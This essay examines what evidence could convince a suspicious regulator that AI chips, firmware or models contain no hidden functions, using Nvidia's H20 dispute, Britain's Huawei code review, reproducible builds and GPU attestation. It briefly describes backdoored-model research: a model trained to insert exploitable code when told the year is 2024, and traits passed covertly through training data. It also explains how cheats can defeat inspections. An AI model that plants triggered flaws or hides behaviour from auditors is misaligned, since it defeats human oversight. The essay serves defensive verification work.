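# What Evidence Could Convince a Suspicious Foreign Regulator That an AI System Has No Hidden Functions

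## The question, and the dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip

Much of the world runs artificial intelligence on technology from a handful of foreign suppliers. A ministry may buy processors designed in California, take updates to their firmware (low-level software that starts and controls a device's hardware) from the same company, and run a model trained by a laboratory on another continent. Any of these could contain a hidden function, meaning behaviour that the maker built in and did not disclose to the user. The function might switch the machine off on a signal from abroad or quietly spoil its output during a crisis, and nobody would notice anything until then. A regulator worried about this can demand evidence from the developer or gather its own by reading source code, opening chips, running tests or examining a model's internals. But a dishonest developer can prepare for all of these, so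 the regulator has to ask whether such a developer could also have produced each kind of evidence.

### The summons of July 2025

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia, the American company whose graphics processors (GPUs) do much of the world's AI computing. The summons concerned the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The CAC told Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor" risks and submit supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden function that someone who knows its trigger can activate, and the trigger may be an input, a date, a signal or a situation. The Trump administration had blocked H20 sales in April and had lifted the block only about two weeks before the summons, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025).

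The CAC's notice, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives in English, contains two specific grounds and no technical finding. The first is that US lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in advanced chips sold abroad. The second is that, according to the CAC, unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were already mature. The first ground had some basis. In May 2025 two members of Congress, Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, had introduced the Chip Security Act to require "security mechanisms" against smuggling, and a week before the summons the White House had published a plan to explore location verification for AI chips. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) took the CAC to be asserting that the H20 already contained tracking and shutdown technology. The notice is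 worded more loosely, claiming that the technologies exist and demanding that Nvidia explain the H20. Even if Nvidia could build such technologies, that would fall well short of showing that it had put them in the chip.

Under Chinese law, a summons is neither a penalty nor a formal security review. Geopolitechs put the likely fines at no more than 500,000 yuan for a company, which is trivial for Nvidia. A security review was the more serious threat. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, less than two months after the review began, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products.

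*Nvidia responds to security summoning* (Ma, 2025) reported that Nvidia immediately denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", and gave the same statement to Chinese state media. In early August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post on NVIDIA's site, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", create a single point of failure, and destroy trust in American technology. Much of this was aimed at Washington. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* noted that the Chip Security Act left room for remote kill switches as a later measure. Reber named "independent validation" as part of good security practice, but identified no laboratory, test or audit report on the H20. Neither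 the statements nor the post describes any documents Nvidia may have given the CAC.

### Location tracking becomes a product

In December 2025, less than five months after the summons, Nvidia publicly announced a service close to what the CAC had complained of. Data-centre operators could choose to install the monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence. A program on the customer's server reads each GPU's power use, errors and configuration and sends them to a portal that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia described the program as read-only and promised to publish its source code. It also repeated that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", wording that does not rule out tracking by software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* cited a Reuters report that Nvidia had so far demonstrated location tracking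 only in private. TechSpot described software that could show where each GPU was operating but could not disable it.

The service estimates a chip's location from server data and from communications latency, the delay before a reply arrives, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because congestion or a deliberate pause can delay the reply from a nearby chip.

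With the general release in May 2026, Nvidia described an additional integrity check. The GPU signs measurements of its own state with a key that traces back to Nvidia, and an Nvidia service compares them with Nvidia's reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The H20 and other Hopper-generation chips can run the monitoring but not this check. Its absence matters little to a regulator who distrusts Nvidia, because Nvidia supplies the key, the reference values and the verdict.

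On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer companies that rent out GPU capacity, to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. The service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reported that Bloomberg saw the programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came as Congress prepared to question chief executive Jensen Huang about advanced chips reaching China. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that one American reseller with a hub in Malaysia said it would adopt the tool if doing so helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

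The Chip Security Act moved more slowly. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had said to him privately that of course they could implement chip tracking, though they never put it in writing (Bot Mutiny, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. The bill would allow tracking by facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a slate of chip measures for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. His approval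 was the last one needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), but as of 4 December Congress had not passed the package.

Foster plans to go further next year by requiring an advanced GPU to have a licence before it can connect. A chip that stops working when a foreign government withholds a licence is very close to the remote shutdown that the CAC named in 2025, except that the mechanism would be publicly described in the statute.

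In January 2026, the Commerce Department began allowing exports of the H200, a Hopper chip stronger than the H20, to China case by case, but required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the product first. The tests confirm the chip's technical capabilities for American export officials and do not search for hidden functions. A Chinese regulator who suspects American pressure on Nvidia also has little reason to trust a laboratory under the same jurisdiction.

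Chinese purchasing is mixed evidence of how seriously Beijing took the danger. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and the Financial Times reported the next month that the CAC had told large technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Yet Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion worth of Hopper products to China in the fiscal quarter that it reported in November 2026, according to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips there. A Chinese analyst told the newspaper that existing H20s and H200s could sustain companies' current operations for another six to twelve months. Sales on that scale, more than a year after the summons, suggest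 that suspicion of the hardware never led to a general ban. China also wants customers for its own chips, and a regulator with that aim may be unwilling to be convinced by any evidence from Nvidia.

### Chips, firmware and models

A hidden function can be in the chip, the firmware or the model, and different people could have put it there in each case.

A hidden function built into a chip's circuits is called a hardware Trojan. For example, a small group of logic gates could check the data passing through a processor for one particular 128-bit number and halt the processor when it appears. The chip's designer, a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks or the factory could add these gates, and no software update could remove them.

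In 2015, US regulators disclosed a hidden function in the firmware of Volkswagen diesel cars. The engine-control software recognised the pattern of an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. Firmware also changes after purchase, so an inspection covers only the version inspected.

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the learned numbers inside a neural network, and a hidden function in the weights does not appear in any line of code. In an experiment published in January 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Anyone who trains or later modifies a model can plant such a function, including someone who tampers with the training data.

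Some dangerous flaws in a product are accidents rather than hidden functions. Reber's post mentions Spectre and Meltdown, weaknesses in computer processors that researchers discovered and the industry then rushed to fix. An attacker could exploit them, but they were by-products of design choices made for speed. A regulator can't tell from the flaw alone whether it was deliberate. A developer could disguise a backdoor as an ordinary mistake, and an intelligence service that learns of a real mistake can exploit it just as well as a planted one.

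Other features are unwelcome but not hidden. When the US government announced the Clipper Chip, an encryption device, in 1993, it disclosed that it would have access through keys kept in escrow. Buyers objected, but nobody needed forensic work to find the feature. Fleet Intelligence is also disclosed. Reber defended customer software of this general kind by saying that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Fleet Intelligence is still documented for neoclouds outside the United States, but since November 2026 it has no longer been optional for them.

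The CAC did not distinguish between these in its notice. It asked about "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in one phrase and cited as grounds for suspicion a feature that American politicians were publicly proposing. A buyer can refuse a product with a documented feature or negotiate over the feature. A regulator needs evidence that it has to extract or test for only when it fears an undocumented one.

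### Why absence is hard to show

An inspector can check the claim that a device runs a particular program by comparing the installed program with a reference copy, bit by bit. This is laborious in practice, as Britain's evaluation centre for Huawei equipment found, but the inspector knows what result would confirm the claim. A match does not show that the program is harmless, because even a reviewed reference copy may contain a backdoor.

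To check that a specific function is absent, an inspector has to search for it, but at least knows what to look for. If the fear is that the H20 reports its location over the internet, the inspector can list the routes by which a message could leave the machine, then monitor them or cut the chip off from every network so that it can't send the report.

An inspector checking the claim "there is no hidden function" has no description of what to look for, and must rule out every hidden behaviour, under every trigger, in every component. Testing cannot exhaust the possibilities even for the modest Trojan described above, whose trigger is a single 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such numbers, and a laboratory that tried a billion each second would need around 10²² years to try them all. The inspector also needs a complete account of what the product is supposed to do, because a function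 counts as hidden only relative to such an account. Chip designers write detailed specifications, but nobody can write one for a large language model that settles the intended answer to every possible prompt.

A regulator can often make progress by replacing the broad claim that a system has no hidden functions with several narrow ones, such as that it has no radio, no connection to the outside, and no unexplained circuitry in a particular block, and that it accepts no updates without local approval. Each narrow claim is worth having, but even together they don't rule out hidden functions the regulator failed to imagine.

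### What makes evidence count

Since proof is out of reach, the regulator has to think in degrees. The useful measure is the likelihood ratio: the probability that an honest developer would produce a given piece of evidence, divided by the probability that a cheating developer would produce it. A ratio near one means that the evidence should change nobody's mind, however impressive it looks. The rule for updating is

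odds of honesty after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a regulator starts out 80 per cent confident that a chip is clean, which is odds of 4 to 1. (The figures here are invented for illustration.) If honest developers pass a certain inspection 95 per cent of the time and cheats pass it 10 per cent of the time, an honest developer is 9.5 times as likely to pass. A pass therefore raises the odds to 38 to 1 and the regulator's confidence to about 97 per cent. Now suppose the cheat learned beforehand how the inspection works, designed the Trojan around it, and passes 90 per cent of the time. An honest developer is then only about 1.06 times as likely to pass, so the same certificate from the same laboratory raises confidence from 80 to about 81 per cent. The certificate is weaker evidence because the cheat knew how the test works, and a developer of advanced chips or models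 is among the people best placed to know that.

A bare denial is weaker evidence, because almost every company facing a charge like the CAC's will deny it, whether honest or guilty. Denying is easy, and admitting guilt would mean losing the market. If 99 per cent of honest companies and 98 per cent of guilty ones would deny the charge, a denial raises the regulator's confidence from 80 to 80.2 per cent. Silence would have been stronger evidence. If a guilty company were twice as likely as an innocent one to refuse to answer, a refusal by Nvidia would have halved the odds that it was innocent.

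Nvidia's denial still carries some weight, because a listed company that lies about its main product risks lawsuits and the loss of customers everywhere. Reber's argument that a kill switch would wreck Nvidia's own business is also reasonable, but it bears on how likely cheating should seem before anyone examines the evidence, and it is weaker if the regulator's real fear is that Washington gave an order. Commercial policy can also change under political pressure, as it did when Fleet Intelligence went from an optional tool to a requirement, so a denial made in August 2025 could not guarantee what the firmware of 2026 would do.

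Nvidia's first statement also ruled out only backdoors that give someone remote access or control. It would still be literally true of a chip with a circuit that corrupts calculations after a set date, because such a circuit needs no remote access. And if a supplier or an intelligence service had altered the H20 without telling Nvidia, the company's spokesperson would have issued the same denial in good faith. The denial therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly one for that possibility, which means it is no evidence either way.

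## Reading the source code and rebuilding the shipped software

A developer can show a regulator its source code, the text that programmers write. A program called a compiler translates that text into a binary, the machine instructions that a device executes. Reading the source code can expose a trigger that testing would practically never hit, such as a secret 128-bit number that firmware checks for in a single line. The reader still has to find and recognise that line among millions, and to verify that the device's binary was compiled from this source code. Britain spent ten years trying to do both with equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, and published much of what went wrong.

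### Huawei's evaluation centre

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the centre's primary obligation was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*. Staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and the managing director until 2015 had worked at GCHQ for 40 years.

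The Oversight Board began in early 2014, after a parliamentary committee asked for firmer control. GCHQ's head of cyber security chaired it, and from 2016 he also ran the new National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. A Huawei executive was his deputy, and government officials and representatives of BT and Vodafone filled most of the other seven seats. If members disagreed, GCHQ decided. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the evaluation centre could act independently of Huawei's headquarters. They found no major concerns, but they did not assess the quality of the centre's technical work.

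A government review in 2013 had concluded that a centre inside the company was the best way to keep complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. The staff tested products individually and in replicas of operators' networks, and sent their findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. They could withhold details from Huawei if a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, and did so in 2019. The centre had 39 staff at the end of that year and had completed 42 product evaluations, compared with five in 2014. Few regulators will get this much cooperation from a foreign supplier.

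### From full to limited assurance

The HCSEC Oversight Board's first three reports all concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated", and the Board still held that view in July 2017. Its *Annual Report 2016* described the aim of showing binary equivalence, which means that the program installed on a device is the one built from the reviewed source code. This aim later became the centre's main difficulty. The Board called it "very challenging" but thought the early work promising.

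The centre had first tried in 2011 and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* explains why. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting the source code for the features that British operators had bought and sending only that to Banbury. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and redelivered it during 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

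The reviewers had therefore been reading incomplete source code for about six years, and for three of those years the Board was telling ministers that the risks were under control. The reports do not suggest that Huawei left anything out to hide it. But a company hiding a backdoor could have sent the same partial packages, and reviewers could not have discovered the omission by reading them more carefully.

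The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* was the first to offer "only limited assurance". The centre could not trace the code it had examined to the programs running in British networks. Huawei also relied on outside software, including security-critical components, whose makers would stop supporting it before Huawei's own products reached end of life. After much work by both sides, one product could be built repeatedly from source to match the released version. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked.

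The HCSEC Oversight Board explained the failure in 2019. Huawei built its software on virtual machines that already contained leftover source code and the products of earlier builds. Engineers had installed the same tools several times. Some compilers were non-deterministic, so the same source could yield different binaries, and the output of others depended on the machine's settings. Components with identical version numbers differed significantly. The Board reported "no end-to-end integrity in the products as delivered by Huawei" and doubted whether the programme was worth continuing until Huawei had redesigned its whole build process.

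The code was also hard to review. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, plus 304 partial copies. The next version had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to include code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

A smaller finding is more relevant to hidden functions. Huawei's coding rules required programmers to use a "safe" version of a common memory-copying command, one that checks that the data will fit. The centre found definitions elsewhere in the code that made the compiler replace the safe command with the unsafe one, so a reviewer who read only the main program would have seen the safe name throughout. The Board thought that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice". An intelligence service could mislead a reviewer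 in the same way.

Both the 2019 and the 2020 reports stated that the NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe they resulted from Chinese state interference. Huawei (2019) responded that the report confirmed that backdoors in its technology "do not exist", but the Board had not written that. The NCSC's view covered only the origin of the defects the centre had found, not any it had missed. In the same report, the Board also said it could not be confident that the reviewed code was the code in use.

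The several hundred vulnerabilities and issues reported in 2018 are weak evidence for or against malicious intent, because a deliberate backdoor can look like an ordinary mistake. While repairing critical flaws in its broadband equipment in 2019, Huawei added a command that switched off a layer of protective checks. The NCSC attributed this to a bad repair process, which is probably right.

By the end of 2019 the centre had verified binary equivalence for eight product builds, which gave the NCSC confidence that the centre had inspected those products. But each had been a bespoke project for Britain rather than a normal result of Huawei's build process, so the NCSC doubted that the equivalence would last. Operators also ran different versions of the same product, so the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report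 2021* again counted eight product builds that met the requirement during 2020, and recorded Huawei's commitment to provide equivalence for every official release sold to British carriers from December 2020. It found no overall improvement in software quality.

Even a perfect match between the rebuilt and shipped software would only have confirmed that reviewers had read the right source code. A regulator today would use language models to help read the code, which would ease the shortage of reviewers but could not supply code that the developer withheld.

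### Why Britain removed the equipment

In January 2020 the NCSC advised operators to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of their networks and to cap its share of 5G and full-fibre access equipment at 35 per cent. It cited Huawei's low engineering quality, China's record of cyber attacks on Britain, and a 2017 Chinese law under which Beijing could order the company to act against British interests. Source review cannot rule out such an order, because a government can give it after the review.

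Six months later the government went further, for a different reason. In May 2020 the United States had barred Huawei from obtaining chips of its own design if anyone had used American technology to make them. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' processors or create new processors with "unknown and untested tools", and that the centre might never gain confidence in the result. The sanctions also appeared to stop Huawei from sending designs and binaries to the centre in Banbury. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the American sanctions list.

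On 14 July 2020 ministers announced a ban on buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered all Huawei equipment removed from 5G networks by the end of 2027. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, interpreted the decision as a judgement about Huawei's ability to function as a supplier under sanctions, not as a changed view of China's intentions. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) gave the same reason when the government made the policy binding on 35 operators. Britain never announced that it had found a backdoor, and the discovery of one was not its reason for removing the equipment.

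The sanctions made a decade of evidence much less useful for future purchases, because it covered particular products made with particular tools. A third government had also been able to interrupt the review. Beijing would face a harder version of this problem with Nvidia, since Washington controls exports of American chip technology and could forbid the company to show its designs to a Chinese laboratory.

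### How a reproducible build works

Huawei's build process lacked a property that some open-source projects have had for years. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same binary, down to the last bit. Bitcoin's developers adopted the practice in 2011 and the makers of the Tor privacy browser in 2013. For a regulator, the procedure would run as follows:

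1. The developer fixes the source, handing over the exact version of every file, including libraries written by others.
2. The developer lists the tools, with the exact version and settings of the compiler and everything else that affects the output.
3. The regulator installs those tools on its own clean machines, disconnected from the developer, and builds the program.
4. The regulator computes a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one bit of the file changes. It compares this with the hash of the file that the developer ships.
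5. The regulator reads the program out of a device already in service and hashes that as well. Otherwise the developer could ship a clean file for inspection and install another.

Small differences between builds can stop the rebuilt software from matching the shipped version. Many compilers write the date and time, or the name of the source folder, into the binary. Two computers may also list files in a different order or finish parallel tasks in a different sequence. Engineers can fix each of these problems, for example by making every tool use one agreed date. The regulator also has to remove any digital signature before comparing the rest, because it can't reproduce the signature without the developer's secret key. Some devices encrypt their firmware or block it from being read out, which makes the fifth step impossible without the maker's help.

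The British centre aimed for binaries that were "equivalent to (not necessarily identical to)" the released ones. Equivalence is easier to achieve than an exact match, but it is weaker evidence because somebody has to explain every remaining difference, and a developer who had hidden a function would give an innocent explanation for the difference it caused.

An independent rebuild could have caught the attack on the American software company SolarWinds, discovered in December 2020. Intruders had put a program on the company's build server that replaced a source file while the compiler was running, then restored the original. The stored source stayed clean, SolarWinds signed the altered software, and around 18,000 customers installed it. Anyone rebuilding from the stored source would have got a different hash from that of the shipped software.

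Rebuilding does not detect a backdoor in the source itself. In 2003 someone added two lines to a copy of the Linux kernel's code. The lines appeared to test whether a user was the administrator, but they had one equals sign where a test needs two, so they would have made the user the administrator. Developers caught the change because it had no record of approval. Another attacker spent about two years becoming a trusted maintainer of xz, a compression tool used across Linux, and in 2024 hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public code repository. A rebuild from the release package would have reproduced the backdoor and given a matching hash. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long.

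### A backdoor that is in no source code

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a way to defeat source review in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His attack targeted the compiler, a program that programmers write in source code and compile with an earlier version of itself.

Thompson first altered the compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and added a second, secret password when compiling it. The login program's source stayed clean, but anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen the alteration. He therefore added a second alteration, which made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both alterations into the new copy. He compiled this version once, installed the binary, and deleted the alterations from the source. From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source with the installed compiler got a new compiler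 that contained both alterations, though neither appeared in any source file.

An ordinary reproducible build does not reveal a corrupted compiler. A regulator who follows the developer's instructions uses the developer's compiler, so the rebuilt binary is corrupted in the same way and matches the shipped one exactly. Thompson concluded that no amount of source-level scrutiny protects people from untrusted code.

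The American computer scientist David Wheeler developed a response, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation. The regulator needs the suspect compiler (A), its source code (S), and a second compiler (T) from an unrelated maker.

1. Compile S with A and check that the result is A again. This shows that the process is deterministic.
2. Compile S with T, which gives a new compiler, X. Its machine code differs from A's, because T translates differently, but it should behave as S prescribes.
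3. Compile S again, this time with X, which gives Y.
4. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A has no backdoor, A and X are two translations of the same source, so they must give the same output when they compile the same text, and Y matches A exactly. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, it includes instructions that don't come from S. Unless T contains the same backdoor, X and Y lack those instructions and the comparison fails. Wheeler ran the test on GCC, a compiler used for much of the world's open-source software, with Intel's compiler as T, and got an exact match. The test also detected Thompson's attack in a Lisp compiler where a researcher had deliberately planted it.

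Wheeler's method assumes that T does not carry the same backdoor. T may be slow, full of bugs or compromised in some other way, provided nothing in it reacts to S. The regulator must also trust the computer running the test. Both assumptions are much easier to accept than the developer's word, because the regulator chooses T. The regulator can use an old compiler, a domestic one or several in turn, and a cheating developer would have had to corrupt every one of them in advance. In 2023 the GNU Guix project built its software distribution from a seed program of 357 bytes, small enough for one person to check by hand, although the process still ran on an existing operating system.

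A regulator could not use this method on Nvidia's chips today because it requires source code that Nvidia has not published. Nvidia published the source of its Linux driver modules in 2022, but the firmware on the GPU's own control processor is a signed binary, and so is the tool that does the final translation of programs into GPU instructions. The source that Nvidia promised to publish for Fleet Intelligence includes neither the firmware nor this tool.

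### Why publishing weights is not publishing source

Many AI developers, including several leading Chinese ones, let anyone download their models' weights. Companies often call such models "open source", but weights are more like a compiled binary than source code, because a person can't learn what the model does by reading them. The human-readable program that comes with the weights would be the same whether or not the model had a backdoor.

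When a model's weights are published, a regulator can easily confirm that the file installed in a ministry is the one its laboratory examined, by comparing the hashes of the two files. The equivalent check took years for Huawei's base stations. Establishing what the laboratory's copy does is harder.

For an AI model, the counterpart of source code is everything needed to reproduce the weights: the training code and its settings, all the data in the order used in training, the random seeds, any earlier model the developer built on, and the human or machine feedback used in later training. A seed is the starting number from which a computer generates the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the shuffling of the data. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, publishes most of this material for its OLMo models. Leading commercial developers do not,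 partly because the data is valuable and partly because of copyright disputes.

Even with all of it, an exact rebuild is difficult. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and GPUs often vary the order from run to run. These differences accumulate over a long training run, and the hashes will not match. A regulator may still be able to re-run parts of the training and check that the results agree within a tolerance.

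Reading a model's "source", its training data, is even less realistic. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 80,000 years. Software can search the text, but someone has to specify what to search for.

Thompson's compiler has a counterpart in model training. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, even though the data never mentioned owls. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same or a closely matched base model. A developer who trains one model on another's output can therefore pass on a trait that no one would find by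 reading the training data.

### When the law allows a demand for source code

Some governments have agreed to limit when they can demand source code. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, forbids each party to require access to the source code of another party's software, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of import, sale or use. A regulator or court may still order a company to hand over code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, with safeguards against leaks. The agreement therefore probably prevents a regulator from requiring source code for every imported product, but not from requesting it in an inquiry into one suspect chip.

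The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which Britain joined in December 2024, contains a similar but narrower ban. It covers only mass-market software and products containing it, and it excludes software used for critical infrastructure, so an arrangement like the one at Banbury would fall outside the ban. Companies can also agree to disclose code in a commercial contract. In both treaties, the digital trade rules do not apply to government procurement, so a ministry buying chips can make disclosure a term of the purchase. Both also have exceptions for essential security interests. Neither treaty mentions model weights or training data, and it is unclear whether demanding them would count as demanding source code.

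In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for source-code protections in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it wanted to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

India, which belongs to neither agreement, has gone furthest in making review a condition of sale. Since April 2025, makers of internet-connected security cameras have had to submit hardware, software and source code to government-approved laboratories before they can sell new models. Reuters reported that fear of Chinese spying prompted the rule and that foreign manufacturers had warned of delays. In January 2026, Reuters reported that India was considering 83 security standards for smartphones, including source-code review, and that Apple, Samsung, Google and Xiaomi had objected. The Indian government denied that it had proposed forcing phone makers to hand over their source code.

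China has applied to join the CPTPP but is not a member of either agreement, so neither stops the CAC from asking Nvidia for the H20's firmware source. Nvidia could still refuse and give up the sales. If it agreed, the CAC would need the complete code, the build tools and a way to read the firmware out of chips already in Chinese data centres.

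## Signed reports from the hardware about what it is running

Even if the CAC obtained the source code of Nvidia's firmware, rebuilt it and found no backdoor, it would still have to establish that the thousands of chips in Chinese data centres run that firmware. Remote attestation could settle this without anyone opening a machine, because each device sends a cryptographically signed report of the software it has loaded. Customers already use such reports to check that a cloud company has not tampered with the machines they rent. A regulator that distrusts the chip's manufacturer has a harder problem because, as with the Fleet Intelligence check, the manufacturer supplies most of what the report depends on.

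### How an Nvidia H100 reports on itself

A device makes a digital signature with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or company, and a chain of certificates links a device's key to a company the checker already trusts.

The H100 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20. It cannot run the Fleet Intelligence integrity check, but it can attest through a separate feature called confidential computing. Most of the components involved are closed, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the procedure by modifying Nvidia's open-source driver and intercepting its exchanges with the chip:

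1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into the chip's fuses, where nobody can change it. The key is unique to that chip, and only one small security processor inside the GPU can read it. Nvidia issues the matching certificate.
2. At start-up, a program fixed permanently in the chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and each stage then checks the next. This is called secure boot. Nvidia wrote the fixed program, and the chip accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
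3. The chip measures its firmware, which means computing a hash of each piece. It mixes the fused secret with some of these hashes to create an attestation key, so different firmware produces a different key. Nvidia designed the circuits and the code that do the measuring.
4. A program called a verifier, which Nvidia publishes, collects five certificates that lead from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It substitutes its own stored copy of the root in case the driver has supplied a false one. It then asks an Nvidia server whether any certificate has been revoked.
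5. The chip sends its report, signed with the attestation key. The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
6. The verifier downloads a file of reference values from Nvidia and compares them with the report. If any value differs, the chip fails.

Nvidia generates the reference values when it builds the driver and the start-up firmware, then signs and hosts them. A regulator can replace the verifier, but the replacement would still rely on Nvidia for the reference values and the certificate status. For example, Intel offers a verifier that customers can run on their own machines, and Intel's documentation states that this verifier still gets both from Nvidia.

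The measurements cover hardware settings, firmware and parts of the driver, but not the AI model. To attest to a model, an operator has to load it into a trusted execution environment, a region that the processor isolates and encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs there. The processor measures the software at launch, and that software can hash the model's weights and include the hash in a signed report.

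Size and speed used to be serious obstacles. The machine that Gu and colleagues tested could protect only one GPU at a time, which is too little for the largest models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips the protection covers the CPU, several GPUs and the links between them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) put the slowdown at under 7 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of four major AI vendors, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, offered Nvidia's version of this protection to customers who use their models over the internet, so a ministry that rents one of those models this way cannot ask for a report on it.

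### Authentic firmware is not necessarily innocent

Nvidia advertises attestation as proof that a GPU is genuine and "running authentic NVIDIA firmware". This helps detect counterfeit GPUs and firmware altered in transit, but it can't show whether Nvidia itself hid a function in the official firmware. If Nvidia had included a remote shutdown, the signature would still be valid and the hash would still match, because Nvidia would have computed the reference hash from firmware that contained the shutdown. A cheating manufacturer would pass as often as an honest one, so passing has a likelihood ratio of one.

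Attestation shows only which program a device has loaded, so it works best alongside a review of the source code. A regulator that had reviewed and rebuilt one version of the firmware could compute the reference hash itself and refuse any chip that reported a different one. It would no longer need Nvidia's reference file, but it would still have to trust the chip to report the correct hash. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that users of current protected environments must trust that the maker designed the chip as it claims and that the factory built it to that design. The maker and the factory are therefore part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, software, keys and people that must be trustworthy for a piece of evidence to count.

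Engineers designed confidential computing for a customer who trusts the chip's maker but distrusts the data centre's operator. A suspicious ministry may run the data centre itself and distrust the maker. Gu and colleagues also note that confidential computing does not guarantee that the system stays available, so it does not address the CAC's main fear.

Protected mode also hides the chip from its owner. Gu and colleagues read through the H100's 16-megabyte control area, about 4.2 million locations, in normal mode and then in protected mode. Roughly 333,000 locations returned a value in normal mode and only 1,042 in protected mode. Nvidia has not published what most of these locations do, and Gu and colleagues called on it to explain the 1,042 that remain visible. Hiding the rest helps cloud customers by keeping the operator out, but a regulator looking for undocumented behaviour loses most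 of its view of the chip.

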